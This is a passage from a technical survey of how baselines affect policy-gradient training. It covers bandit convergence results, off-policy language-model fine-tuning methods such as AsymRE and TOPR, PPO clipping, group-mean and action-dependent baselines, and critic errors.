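| 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

They conjecture that on hard problems the average of (1 − *p*)² shrinks like *t*^(−Δ/step size), and the table fits this well. Making runs four times as long should multiply the share of failed runs by 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 at a step size of 0.2 and by 4^(−0.2) = 0.76 at a step size of 0.5. The observed factors are 0.47 and 0.78. If the trend at a step size of 0.5 continued, the share of failed runs would take about 18 billion steps to fall to 1 percent.

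### More than two actions

Baudry and colleagues prove that the step size must also shrink in proportion to 1/*K* as the number of actions *K* grows to guarantee logarithmic regret, and they conjecture that the boundary is near 2Δ/*K*. In an experiment with ten actions and a gap of 0.1, about 30 percent of runs at a step size of 0.5 had failed after 20,000 steps.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, found a stricter limit on the step size in a continuous-time model of the ordinary gradient. If the two best actions differ by a small gap Δ and the others are much worse, the step size may have to be as small as a constant times Δ². Otherwise regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run, although the policy still learns in the limit. For a gap of 0.002, a limit proportional to Δ² is about 500 times smaller than one proportional to Δ,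 ignoring constants. The example needs several bad actions, but their number only has to grow logarithmically with the length of the run.

The bad actions matter because they make both good actions look better than average at first. The best action's preference changes relative to that of the second-best, on average, by the step size times

π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂) × *D*,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities and *D* is the policy's current average loss. Suppose that chance has given the best action 10 percent and the second-best 12 percent, that the gap is 0.002, and that each of the remaining actions costs 1. The expression is then about −0.015, so even the exact gradient increases the second-best action's lead. In Lattimore's words, the policy "picks a winner" between the two more or less at random. By the time the bad actions have disappeared, the policy faces a two-action problem from a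 very poor start.

Lattimore later proved a matching guarantee for ordinary discrete steps in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026). Over a run of n steps, regret grows only as a power of log n if the step size is at most of order Δ²/(Δ_max log n), where Δ_max is the largest gap.

A constant baseline has no effect in Lattimore's continuous-time model. The model averages over the choice of action and keeps only the noise in the rewards, so a constant shift cancels. The analysis is therefore evidence about step sizes. In real training, a poor baseline adds noise from the choice of action, which could plausibly help the wrong action gain an early lead.

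### How the baseline affects finite runs

Baudry and colleagues show that larger steps are safe when rewards are typically small. If the average of every power of the reward from the second upwards is at most *s*², the step-size boundary moves from about Δ to about Δ/*s*². They do not study baselines, but subtracting one leaves Δ unchanged and can make *s*² much smaller, so it may also make larger steps safe.

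If two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 95 and 85 percent and otherwise give 0, the gap is 0.1. Without a baseline, *s*² is 0.95, and the theorem guarantees logarithmic regret for step sizes up to about 0.10. With a baseline of 0.9, *s*² falls to 0.13 and the limit rises to about 0.52. A baseline of −1 lowers the limit to about 0.025. These are sufficient conditions, so larger steps may also work. The small-step theorem in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* also permits larger steps when a baseline reduces the range of the shifted rewards.

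A baseline can do little when the rewards are very noisy. In the hard problem with rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting the better action's average reward as a baseline lowers its average squared reward only from 1 to 0.99.

Two further results by Baudry and colleagues suggest that the baseline has a larger effect when rewards are noise-free. If the best action always gives a reward of 0 and all others give the same negative reward, regret grows logarithmically at every step size. Adding a constant to all these rewards and using the best reward as the baseline gives an equivalent problem. But if rewards are nonnegative and there is no baseline, a step size that is large enough for a given run length makes regret proportional to that length.

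An example with two actions shows the difference. The actions always pay 1 and 0.9, their starting preferences are equal, and the step size is 16. Half of all runs take the worse action first, and without a baseline, that single update lowers the better action's probability to about 1 in 1.8 million. About 45 percent of all runs then never try the better action in their first million steps. Half of the runs that start with the worse action would still not have tried the better one after about 29 trillion steps.

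With a baseline of 1, pulling the better action leaves the policy unchanged, and pulling the worse one always makes the better one more likely, so no run gets stuck. *Small steps no more* covers training both with and without the baseline, so both versions converge to the better action with probability one in the limit. However, a developer who can train for only a million steps would see almost half of the runs fail without the baseline.

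A baseline near the policy's average reward can slow improvement. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* reports simulations with ten actions, very noisy rewards and a step size of 0.01, in which the best action started with a probability of 2 or 3 percent. Runs with a running-average baseline improved more slowly than runs without a baseline. According to the paper, the running average was close to the reward of the inferior action that the policy mostly pulled, so pulling the best action raised its preference only slightly. Both versions have the same average update at any given policy, so the runs without a baseline probably improved faster because their updates were noisier, which occasionally moved a run off the plateau.

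The table below compares long-run results for bandits with what can happen in a finite run. Unless noted otherwise, samples come from the current policy.

| Update rule | Baseline | Long-run result | Finite-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, any constant step size | None, or any constant | Best action with probability one if no rewards tie | With large steps, some runs stay on an inferior action for over a million steps |
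| Ordinary gradient, small constant steps, uniform start | Any computed from past data, with bounded advantages | Best action with probability one | Regret grows logarithmically, but the permitted steps can be very small |
| Ordinary gradient, two actions, shrinking steps | Any bounded | Best action in probability | Negative baselines can cause long delays |
| Natural gradient | None, or minimum-variance | Some runs can stay on an inferior action forever | An early streak can decide the outcome |
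| Natural gradient | Exact value | Best action with probability one | One simulated run spent about 8 million steps on a plateau |
| Natural gradient, samples from a policy that keeps trying every action | Any bounded | Best action in probability | Very slow when there are many actions |

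## When the data come from an older policy

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged requires samples from the policy being trained. In language-model training, the samples often come from an older copy of the policy. Unless the algorithm corrects for the difference, the baseline changes the average update, and two baselines can lead to different policies even with unlimited data.

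### Why language-model training is rarely on-policy

In strictly on-policy training, the model writes a batch of answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer makes one update and discards the batch. The next batch can start only when the new weights have reached the machines that generate answers. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) notes that rewards for code, web tasks or human feedback can take minutes or hours to arrive. To reduce this waiting, developers often generate answers while training continues and make several updates from each batch.

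*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two settings that determine how old the samples are. If the generating machines receive new weights after every fourth update, the batches in each cycle are zero, one, two and three updates old. If the trainer instead keeps a queue of four batches, every batch is four updates old when the trainer uses it.

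### How the baseline enters the average update

Suppose a model can give answer A, with reward 0, or answer B, with reward 1. The data policy, the older copy of the model that generated the samples, chose A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The current policy chooses each half the time, but the trainer still uses the old samples.

With a baseline of *b*, a sample of A changes the preference for A by the step size times (0 − *b*) × 0.5, and a sample of B changes it by the step size times −(1 − *b*) × 0.5. Leaving out the step size, the average is

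0.8 × (−*b*) × 0.5 − 0.2 × (1 − *b*) × 0.5 = −0.1 − 0.3*b*.

With a baseline of 0, the average push on A is −0.1, so training makes A, the worse answer, less likely. With a baseline of −1, the push is +0.2, and training makes A more likely. If the samples came from the current policy, the average push would be −0.25 for every baseline.

The endpoint changes as well if training continues on the same data:

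| Baseline | Average push on A at even odds, old data | Same, fresh data | Final probability of A on the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.20 | −0.25 | 67% |
| −⅓ | 0 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0% |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.25 | 0% |

To see where these endpoints come from, write μ(*y*) for the data policy's probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) for the current policy's, and *V* for the average reward in the data, here 0.2. The average push on the preference for *y* is

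μ(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *b*) − (*V* − *b*) × π(*y*).

For answer A and a baseline of −1, this is 0.8 − 1.2 π(A), which reaches zero when π(A) = 2/3. With a baseline of 0, it is −0.2 π(A), so A keeps losing probability until only B remains.

The terms that contain the baseline add up to −*b* × (μ(*y*) − π(*y*)). This sum is zero when the data policy μ and the current policy π are the same, so the baseline does not affect the expected first update after the data policy is refreshed. Its influence grows as the current policy moves away from the data policy.

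### A pull towards the old data

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, express the same effect as part of the loss that the uncorrected update minimizes. They measure the distance between policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(μ‖π) is the average of log(μ/π) over samples from μ. It is zero when the policies are identical, and it becomes large when π gives a low probability to answers that μ often produces. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the loss as

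constant + *R*⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π) − *R*⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π) − *b* KL(μ‖π).

Here μ⁺ is the data policy restricted to answers with positive rewards and reweighted in proportion to those rewards, and *R*⁺ is the average amount of positive reward per sample. The symbols μ⁻ and *R*⁻ are the equivalents for negative rewards. Training therefore moves the policy towards the answers in the data with positive rewards and away from those with negative rewards. The last term comes from the baseline, and it pulls the policy towards the data policy as a whole if the baseline is negative and pushes it away if the baseline is positive.

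The proof is that the baseline adds *b* times the average of log π over the data to the loss, and that average equals a constant minus KL(μ‖π).

Negative rewards can make training unstable, because their term in the loss can fall without limit as the probability of a single bad answer approaches zero. In on-policy training, the policy samples a bad answer less often as its probability falls, so the answer has less effect on the updates. In a fixed data set, the answer appears just as often however unlikely the policy makes it. A baseline can guarantee stability with fixed data, but in general only if it is as low as the worst reward. At that level, the worst answers have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

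Yao and colleagues start from the group mean instead of zero. If the baseline is the mean minus β, the loss is the usual one plus

−β × the average of log π over the old answers.

This is the standard loss for training a model to imitate a set of texts. Lowering the baseline by β is therefore equivalent to keeping the mean baseline and also training the model to imitate all of the old model's answers, including the wrong ones, with weight β.

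On fixed data, a low baseline leads the new policy to reproduce the variety of the old one, because the updates reinforce everything in the data and do not change which samples the trainer uses next. In on-policy training, Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline led to early commitment instead.

### The change of regime at the average reward

Arnal and colleagues studied the uncorrected update with an adjustable baseline, which they call Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE). They accept that the baseline affects only variance in on-policy training, but reject that claim for off-policy training.

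The main theorem covers softmax policies with a separate parameter for each answer. It assumes that training uses the exact average update and that the data policy gives every answer a positive probability. The result depends on how the baseline compares with *V*, the data policy's average reward.

- **Below *V*,** training converges to one policy, whatever the starting point. The final probability of *y* is μ(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *b*) − τ, divided by *V* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. The constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Lowering the baseline never removes an answer from the final policy and may keep more of them.
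- **At *V*,** only the answer with the largest value of μ(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*) survives, unless several tie.
- **Above *V*,** the final policy can depend on the starting point.

The change comes from the second part of the formula for the average push, −(*V* − *b*) × π(*y*). When *b* is below *V*, this term reduces the push on an answer more as the answer becomes more likely. When *b* equals *V*, the term is zero and the pushes no longer depend on the current policy, so the answer with the largest push takes over. When *b* is above *V*, the term favours answers that are already likely.

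With *V* as the baseline, the policy can converge to an answer that isn't the best one, because the push on each answer depends on its frequency in the data as well as its reward. Yao and colleagues give an example with three arms whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The old data contain them in shares of 30, 60 and 10 percent, so the average reward is 0.58. With that average as the baseline, the pushes on the arms are −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The policy converges to the second-best arm because the best one is too rare in the data.

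The theorem also gives the result for other baselines in this bandit. The last column assumes that each time training converges, the trainer collects new data from the resulting policy and starts another round with the same baseline.

| Baseline | Final shares on the first data set | Average reward | With new data each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19%, 68%, 13% | 0.67 | Best arm leads from round 18 |
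| 0 | 0%, 83%, 17% | 0.83 | Best arm leads from round 9 |
| 0.3 | 0%, 91%, 9% | 0.82 | Best arm leads from round 8 |
| 0.58 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | Stays on the second-best arm |

A second theorem by Arnal and colleagues covers such repeated rounds. If the baseline is below *V* at the start, no round lowers the average reward. Training approaches the best answer only if the baseline is below a threshold, which is 0.4 in this bandit. At or above the threshold, the first round eliminates the best arm, and new data can't bring it back because the policy no longer samples it. A very low baseline avoids this but makes training slow.

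Arnal and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation with 100 arms, whose average rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The data policy's average reward was about 0.54. The final policy still used many arms when the baseline was just below that level, but used only one when the baseline was at or above it. They then ran 40 rounds of 500 updates each. Runs with baselines at or above the data policy's average stayed on an inferior arm, and runs with a baseline of 0.525 ended with lower rewards than runs with baselines of 0.5 or less.

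*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general boundary that covers both discrete and continuous actions. A stable equilibrium with finite parameters can exist only if the total positive advantage in the reused data is larger than the total negative advantage. If the totals are equal, the parameters generally drift without end. Subtracting the data's average reward, the most common baseline, makes the totals equal and so puts training on this boundary. In the paper's simulations, some negative feedback raised the reward above what positive examples alone achieved, but too much lowered it again.

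### The language-model runs

For language models, Arnal and colleagues set a separate baseline for each prompt, because the average reward differs between prompts. Each baseline was the mean reward of eight answers to the prompt plus an adjustable shift, δV. They trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The copy of the model that generated the answers received new weights only every 250 updates.

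Training accuracy tended to improve as the shift rose towards zero, and test accuracy showed the same trend less strongly. At zero or above, both collapsed, and larger shifts led to earlier collapses. In a repeat with Llama 8B, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 were more stable. Arnal and colleagues suggest a shift of about −0.1, but note that definitive conclusions need larger experiments.

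These runs are good evidence that a small change in the baseline can determine whether off-policy training succeeds, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The theorem predicts that the policy will concentrate on one answer per prompt, which can still earn a good reward in a bandit. Arnal and colleagues argue that a language model suffers more because it needs variety to handle many different problems, and they found that entropy fell faster with higher baselines. But the theorem assumes each answer has its own parameter, so it does not cover a network whose weights affect all prompts. The 250-update lag was also long, and a shorter one would give the baseline less influence.

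Later papers write the baseline shift with different signs. The original paper sets the baseline to the mean plus δV and recommends a negative δV. Yao and colleagues subtract a positive β, which is equivalent. Under a heading about biasing training towards negatives, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) sets the baseline to the mean plus δ and recommends a δ of 0.01. Taken literally, that formula raises the baseline into the range where the original paper's runs collapsed.

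Tests by other groups show smaller benefits. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics test sets. AsymRE had the higher average score, 48.4 against 46.4, but did worse on all three sets drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions. Huo and colleagues trained a small model on a fixed bank of answers to arithmetic puzzles. The model solved 14.4 percent of new puzzles within eight attempts when trained with AsymRE and 15.7 percent when trained with their own method. Their method gives less weight to bad answers that the current policy has become unlikely to give.

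### The balance of positive and negative examples

Le Roux and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), that gives good answers full weight and bad answers a weight of π/μ, capped at 1. A bad answer's influence therefore fades as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it.

The main TOPR experiments trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and on MATH, with rewards of 1 and −1. Uncorrected REINFORCE without a baseline improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs were invalid. Training only on correct answers was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

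With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline between those values changes the weight of each correct answer to 1 − *b* and of each wrong one to 1 + *b*. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, the correct ones have an effective share of

*p*(1 − *b*) / (1 + (1 − 2*p*)*b*).

Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K data sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10 percent correct and one with 50 percent. They then varied the baseline to set the effective share of correct answers anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. On both data sets, accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10 to 20 percent and fell markedly above 50 percent. The optimum was similar on MATH.

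The formula gives an effective share of 50 percent whenever the baseline equals the average reward. The best baselines in these experiments were therefore well above the average reward. For the data set with 50 percent correct answers, the average is 0 and the best baselines are roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For the other data set, the average is −0.8 and the best baselines are roughly −0.4 to 0. Arnal and colleagues, by contrast, recommend a baseline slightly below the average.

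The disagreement probably arises because the two algorithms handle bad answers differently. In AsymRE, a bad answer keeps its full weight no matter how unlikely the current policy is to produce it, so too much negative feedback destabilizes training. TOPR reduces that weight as the answer becomes less likely, so it can make more use of bad answers. If this explanation is right, no single rule about whether to raise or lower the baseline holds for all off-policy training.

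Every question in the TOPR experiments had the same baseline, so changing the baseline also changed how much each question counted. With a baseline of 0.8, a correct answer has a weight of 0.2 and a wrong one a weight of 1.8. A question that the model gets right 10 percent of the time counts about 4.6 times as much as one it gets right 90 percent of the time. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on hard questions may improve generalization. Their results therefore show that the level of the baseline matters, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from a weaker pull towards the old data.

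### Which baselines keep the best policy in place

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when the optimal policy is a stationary point of an off-policy update, meaning that the average update to every parameter is zero at that policy. They allow any weighting of the samples and any baseline that depends only on the prompt and the current policy. The update may also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward of an answer by β log(π/π_ref) to keep the policy close to a reference policy.

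Without the penalty, the weights at the optimal policy must be proportional to full importance weights for every answer whose reward differs from the baseline. With the penalty, the baseline can instead equal the optimal soft value, which is the highest average reward minus the penalty that any policy can achieve.

The alternative works because at the optimal policy, every answer has the same reward after the penalty. Take answers A and B again, with a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half and a penalty strength of 1. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 27 percent and B 73 percent. The rewards after the penalty are

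- for A: 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62
- for B: 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62.

A baseline of 0.62 makes both advantages zero, so the average push is zero whatever mixture of answers the data contain. With a baseline of 0 and the old data, the average push on A at this policy is about +0.33, and training moves away from the optimum.

The group mean meets the condition if the algorithm applies the penalty to each reward before averaging, because the mean of identical numbers is that same number. This reasoning applies only when each answer leads to a fixed outcome, which is true when a model only writes text but not when it acts in an unpredictable environment.

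An update can fail this condition and still reach the best policy. In the original example without a penalty, a baseline of 0.1 leads to a policy that always chooses B. The average push on A's preference there is −0.08, so the policy is not stationary by this definition, but A's probability is already zero and can't fall further. In the three-armed bandit, the same kind of failure can also lead to an inferior arm.

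### Why a lower baseline acts as pessimism

Cao and colleagues also explain why lowering the baseline by a constant δ can help, even though the optimal policy is then no longer exactly stationary. Off-policy data may contain few or no examples of some answers, so a policy can drift towards answers whose quality can't be confirmed from the data. Lowering the probability of answers in the data makes this worse, because that probability shifts to other answers. Research on learning from fixed data usually addresses the problem with pessimism, which means assuming the worst about whatever remains uncertain given the data.

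Under certain conditions, lowering the baseline is provably equivalent to a game between the learner and an adversary. The adversary chooses a model of the rewards that fits the data reasonably well but makes the learner's policy look as bad as possible compared with the policy that generated the data. The learner chooses the policy that does best against this adversary. It gains little by moving to answers outside the data, because the adversary can choose a model that gives those answers low rewards.

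With the shift, their guarantee is that the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, up to an error that shrinks like 1/√*n* for *n* prompts. Without it, the guarantee requires data that cover every policy the learner might choose.

The theory supports the direction in which Arnal and colleagues shift the baseline more than the size of their shift. The shift in the theorem shrinks like 1/√*n* and is about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, far smaller than the 0.1 they chose. The theorem also requires a KL penalty, which the main version of AsymRE lacks, so it does not directly explain the language-model runs.

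### Full importance weighting and its cost

A defender of the variance-only view can reply that all these effects come from leaving out the importance weights. The reply is correct as far as the average update is concerned. In the first example, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The average push on A becomes

0.8 × 0.625 × (−*b*) × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 × (1 − *b*) × 0.5 = −0.25,

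the same as with fresh data, for every baseline. The convergence result by Chung and colleagues for separate behaviour policies relies on these weights.

The weight for a whole answer is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so the variance of the weight typically grows exponentially with the length of the answer, as Cao and colleagues note. Suppose that at each step the data policy chose between two tokens with equal probability, and the current policy now chooses them 55 and 45 percent of the time. The average squared ratio for one token is only 1.01. Over 1,000 independent tokens it is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, although the average weight is still 1. A few samples then dominate the update, while most have almost no effect on it.

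Le Roux and colleagues tested full weighting on GSM8K. With their default settings, it performed as well as TOPR, although the gradients grew steadily during training. They then used a data set with 60 percent wrong answers and a much looser limit on gradient size. By the end of training, 31 percent of the fully weighted model's solutions had bad reasoning, compared with 12 percent of the original model's. TOPR still improved on the original model under the same conditions.

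Some systems cannot compute the weights because they do not have the data policy's probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) argues that good and bad answers can then affect the loss on different scales, so their effects no longer balance even if the advantages sum to zero.

A common compromise is to cap the weights, which makes the average update depend on the baseline again. The first example shows by how much:

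| Importance weights | Average push on A |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1 − 0.3*b* |
| Capped at 1 | −0.1 − 0.15*b* |
| Exact | −0.25 |

Le Roux and colleagues show that with capped weights, a negative baseline holds back only answers whose probability has risen above the cap times their probability in the data. A positive baseline pushes those answers up further and makes the policy more deterministic.

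## Clipping, normalization and estimated baselines

Even when the data are nearly on-policy, practical algorithms differ in several other ways from the one analyzed in the textbook proof. Some of these differences only rescale the expected update, which is equivalent to changing the step size. Others change its direction, so they can lead training to a different policy.

| Step | Effect on the expected update |
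|---|---|
| PPO clipping, first update of a fresh batch | None |
| PPO clipping, later updates | Size and direction |
| Group mean | Size only |
| Leave-one-out mean | None |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Direction |
| Action-dependent baseline | None with an exact correction, otherwise direction |
| Critic used only as a baseline | None |
| Critic that also replaces later rewards | Direction |
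| Value loss in layers shared with the policy | Direction |
| Adaptive optimizer | Size and direction |

The group rows assume that an answer's reward does not depend on the other answers in its group.

### PPO clipping

PPO uses clipping to limit how far its repeated updates from one batch can move the policy. For each sampled action, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. In language models, every token has its own ratio. PPO maximizes the average of

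min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where *A* is the advantage, ε is a small number such as 0.2, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

If the advantage is positive, this expression stops growing once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and the sample no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is negative, the sample stops contributing once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Which side PPO clips therefore depends on the sign of the advantage, which depends on the baseline. Suppose an action with a reward of 0.7 has become 1.3 times as likely as it was when the batch was collected. With a baseline of 0, its advantage is +0.7 and clipping removes it from the update. With a baseline of 1, its advantage is −0.3 and the update makes it less likely.

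On the first update of a fresh batch, the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and no sample is outside the clipping range. The expected update is therefore the ordinary policy gradient, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Han and Hu note that in large systems, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, so some ratios may differ from 1 even on the first update.

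The earlier example with two answers shows what happens after the first update. In the batch, 80 percent of the answers are A, with a reward of 0, and 20 percent are B, with a reward of 1. This time the current policy starts equal to the data policy, and the trainer makes many small updates from the same large batch, with ε set to 0.2.

| Baseline | Average first push on the log-odds of B | Probability of B when the updates stop |
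|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.16 | 24% |
| 0.2 | +0.16 | 36% |
| 1 | +0.16 | 36% |

With a baseline of 0, only the B answers have a nonzero advantage, and clipping removes their gradient once B is 1.2 times as likely as before. With a baseline of 1, only the A answers contribute, until A's probability falls below 64 percent, which is 0.8 times its old level. With a baseline of 0.2, both contribute at first, but only the A answers do after B reaches 24 percent.

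Both limits still favour B, so with two answers, clipping mainly affects the speed of training. With more answers, it can remove the gradient for some and not others, which also changes the direction of the update. This doesn't necessarily change where training ends. Gao and colleagues note that once a policy has settled, the ratios stay at 1 and clipping has no effect. In their simulations with group-mean baselines and up to eight passes over each batch, the final probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.074 in total.

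*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the prediction for fresh batches. It compares the group mean with fixed baselines of 0 and 1 in strictly on-policy training, where no data is reused. With a baseline of 0, only correct answers contribute, and with a baseline of 1, only wrong ones do. All three versions reached similar accuracy on single attempts. Earlier work had found an advantage for training only on wrong answers, and the paper mentions clipping as a possible source of bias in such comparisons.

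Clipping also affects how varied a model's outputs remain. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, while clipping at the upper limit reduces it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that loosening the lower limit lets unlikely tokens with negative advantages lose probability faster, which should make entropy fall faster. Raising the baseline makes more advantages negative, so the lower limit applies to more samples.

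Han and Hu correct for clipped weights that do not depend on the sign of the advantage. For each token, they subtract the average weighted gradient over the whole vocabulary. The corrected gradients average to zero, so a constant baseline again drops out of the expected update. Subtracting only the group mean is generally not enough when each token has its own weight.

### Group means and leave-one-out baselines

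The earlier result that the group mean only shrinks the expected update has a short proof. For a group of *G* independent answers, let *r*ᵢ be the reward of answer *i* and *g*ᵢ the gradient of its log-probability. The mean contributes

E[*r̄* *g*ᵢ] = (1/*G*) E[*r*ᵢ *g*ᵢ] + (1/*G*) Σ E[*r*ⱼ] E[*g*ᵢ],

where the sum runs over the other answers *j*. The expectations in the sum separate because the answers are independent, and E[*g*ᵢ] is zero, as in the textbook proof. The first term is 1/*G* times the expected gradient. Subtracting it leaves

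E[(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) *g*ᵢ] = (1 − 1/*G*) × the expected gradient.

With a leave-one-out baseline, the first term disappears, so the expected gradient is exact. The group mean shrinks the update by half for a group of two, but by only 6 percent for a group of sixteen. *What Broke & Why*, a guide based on practical training runs, calls the difference between the two methods modest at reasonable group sizes.

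*Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same factor for multi-turn tasks, where each group consists of attempts at the same turn. If groups differ in size, so does the factor, and using the group mean as the baseline gives small groups less weight. This can slightly change the direction of the combined update, a problem that leave-one-out baselines avoid.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the direction of the combined update because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which rescales all prompts equally.

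The proof also fails if one answer affects another's reward. Developers use such rewards to encourage variety, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Gao and colleagues show that the group mean then changes the objective. The correct gradient credits an answer with its own reward plus its full effect on the others' rewards. With the group mean, that effect has a weight of −1/(*G* − 1) relative to the answer's own reward, so training favors answers that lower the others' rewards. Leaving the answer's own reward out of the mean doesn't fix this, because the relative weight stays the same.

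In a group of two, both answers receive the same bonus for differing from each other. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels that bonus, so the update is the same as it would be without it. The bonus keeps only a third of its proper weight in a group of four and three sevenths in a group of eight.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of survey answers in various countries. The table shows the squared error on new questions; the untrained model's error was 0.197.

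| Method | Two answers per question | Eight answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.491 | 0.179 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 0.131 | Same expected update as with two |
| Corrected gradient | 0.081 | 0.077 |

With two answers per question and the group mean as the baseline, the model nearly always gave the same answer, usually the majority one. Training was fully on-policy, with one update per batch, and the choice of baseline still clearly changed the final policy. This happened because the other rewards in the group were no longer independent of the answer, so their mean was not a valid baseline.

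### Action-dependent baselines

A baseline may depend on the action if the algorithm adds back what subtracting the baseline removes from the gradient on average. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the baseline for action *a* in situation *s*, the correction is the gradient of φ's average over the policy's actions. In 2017 and 2018, several groups reported that such baselines greatly reduced variance and improved learning in simulated robots.

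Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, traced these gains to other causes. They split the variance into three parts, from the situations in the batch, the action sampled in each situation, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the second part. In their tests on simulated robots, learned action-dependent baselines gave about the same variance as ordinary ones, and errors in the learned value function mattered much more.

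They then examined the published code and found several problems:

- **Partial normalization.** The code for Q-Prop, one of the methods, divided the advantages by their standard deviation but did not divide the correction term. The two parts no longer matched, which biased the gradient. When Tucker and colleagues fixed this, Q-Prop did no better than the standard method without it. The biased version had outperformed both.
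- **A poorly trained value function.** Another group had reported variance reductions of up to a factor of a million. An ordinary baseline achieved a comparable reduction in the same code.
- **Fitting the baseline to the current batch.** The same group trained its baseline on a batch before using it on that batch. A flexible network can then memorize the rewards and make every advantage zero. The biased version did best on one simulated robot but was unstable on another.

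These results show that the improvements were not evidence for unbiased variance reduction. Bias is not necessarily harmful, however, since some biased versions learned faster.

Later methods for language models avoid the same-batch problem. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the estimate made before that answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* predicts the baseline from the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, which would normally make the baseline depend on the action. The method therefore generates two answers to each prompt and uses the activity from each to predict the baseline for the other. Because the answers are independent, the expected gradient stays correct.

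In tests with two models on six kinds of reasoning task, this method outperformed a strong variant of GRPO and had lower gradient variance. Part of the benefit may come from needing only two answers per prompt. When the total number of answers is fixed, using more per prompt gives a better baseline but leaves fewer prompts in the batch. The paper proves that this tradeoff increases the part of the variance that comes from differences between prompts.

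### Critics that make errors

A critic used only as a baseline can be wrong without biasing the expected update. Many algorithms also use the critic to replace later rewards. They add the rewards from the next few steps to the critic's prediction for the situation that follows. Tucker and colleagues note that this reduces variance but biases the gradient unless the critic is exactly right. If the critic overrates the situation after one action by 0.2, that action's advantage is 0.2 too high every time the policy samples it, so collecting more data does not correct the error.

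Critics can be very inaccurate in language-model training. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true value at many points within an answer by generating several continuations from each. These estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat.

*T1* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, avoids most of the bias. Its critic is a second copy of the full model, but it serves only as a baseline because the settings use complete returns. The system also computes advantages before updating the critic on the batch. In related runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, doubling the critic's learning rate raised its explained variance from −39 to 0.11, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than a constant. With complete returns, a poor critic makes updates noisier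 but doesn't change their average.

### Networks that share layers

In many systems, the policy and the critic share most of their layers to save computation. Training the critic to predict returns also changes the policy's features. The textbook theorem does not cover this effect.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that sharing features between the policy and the critic can make the policy fail in new environments. In their example from the video game Ninja, two levels begin with the same layout but different backgrounds. Moving right is best in both, but the agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so the values differ. A critic can learn to tell the levels apart by background colour, and a policy that shares its features may then rely on the background too.

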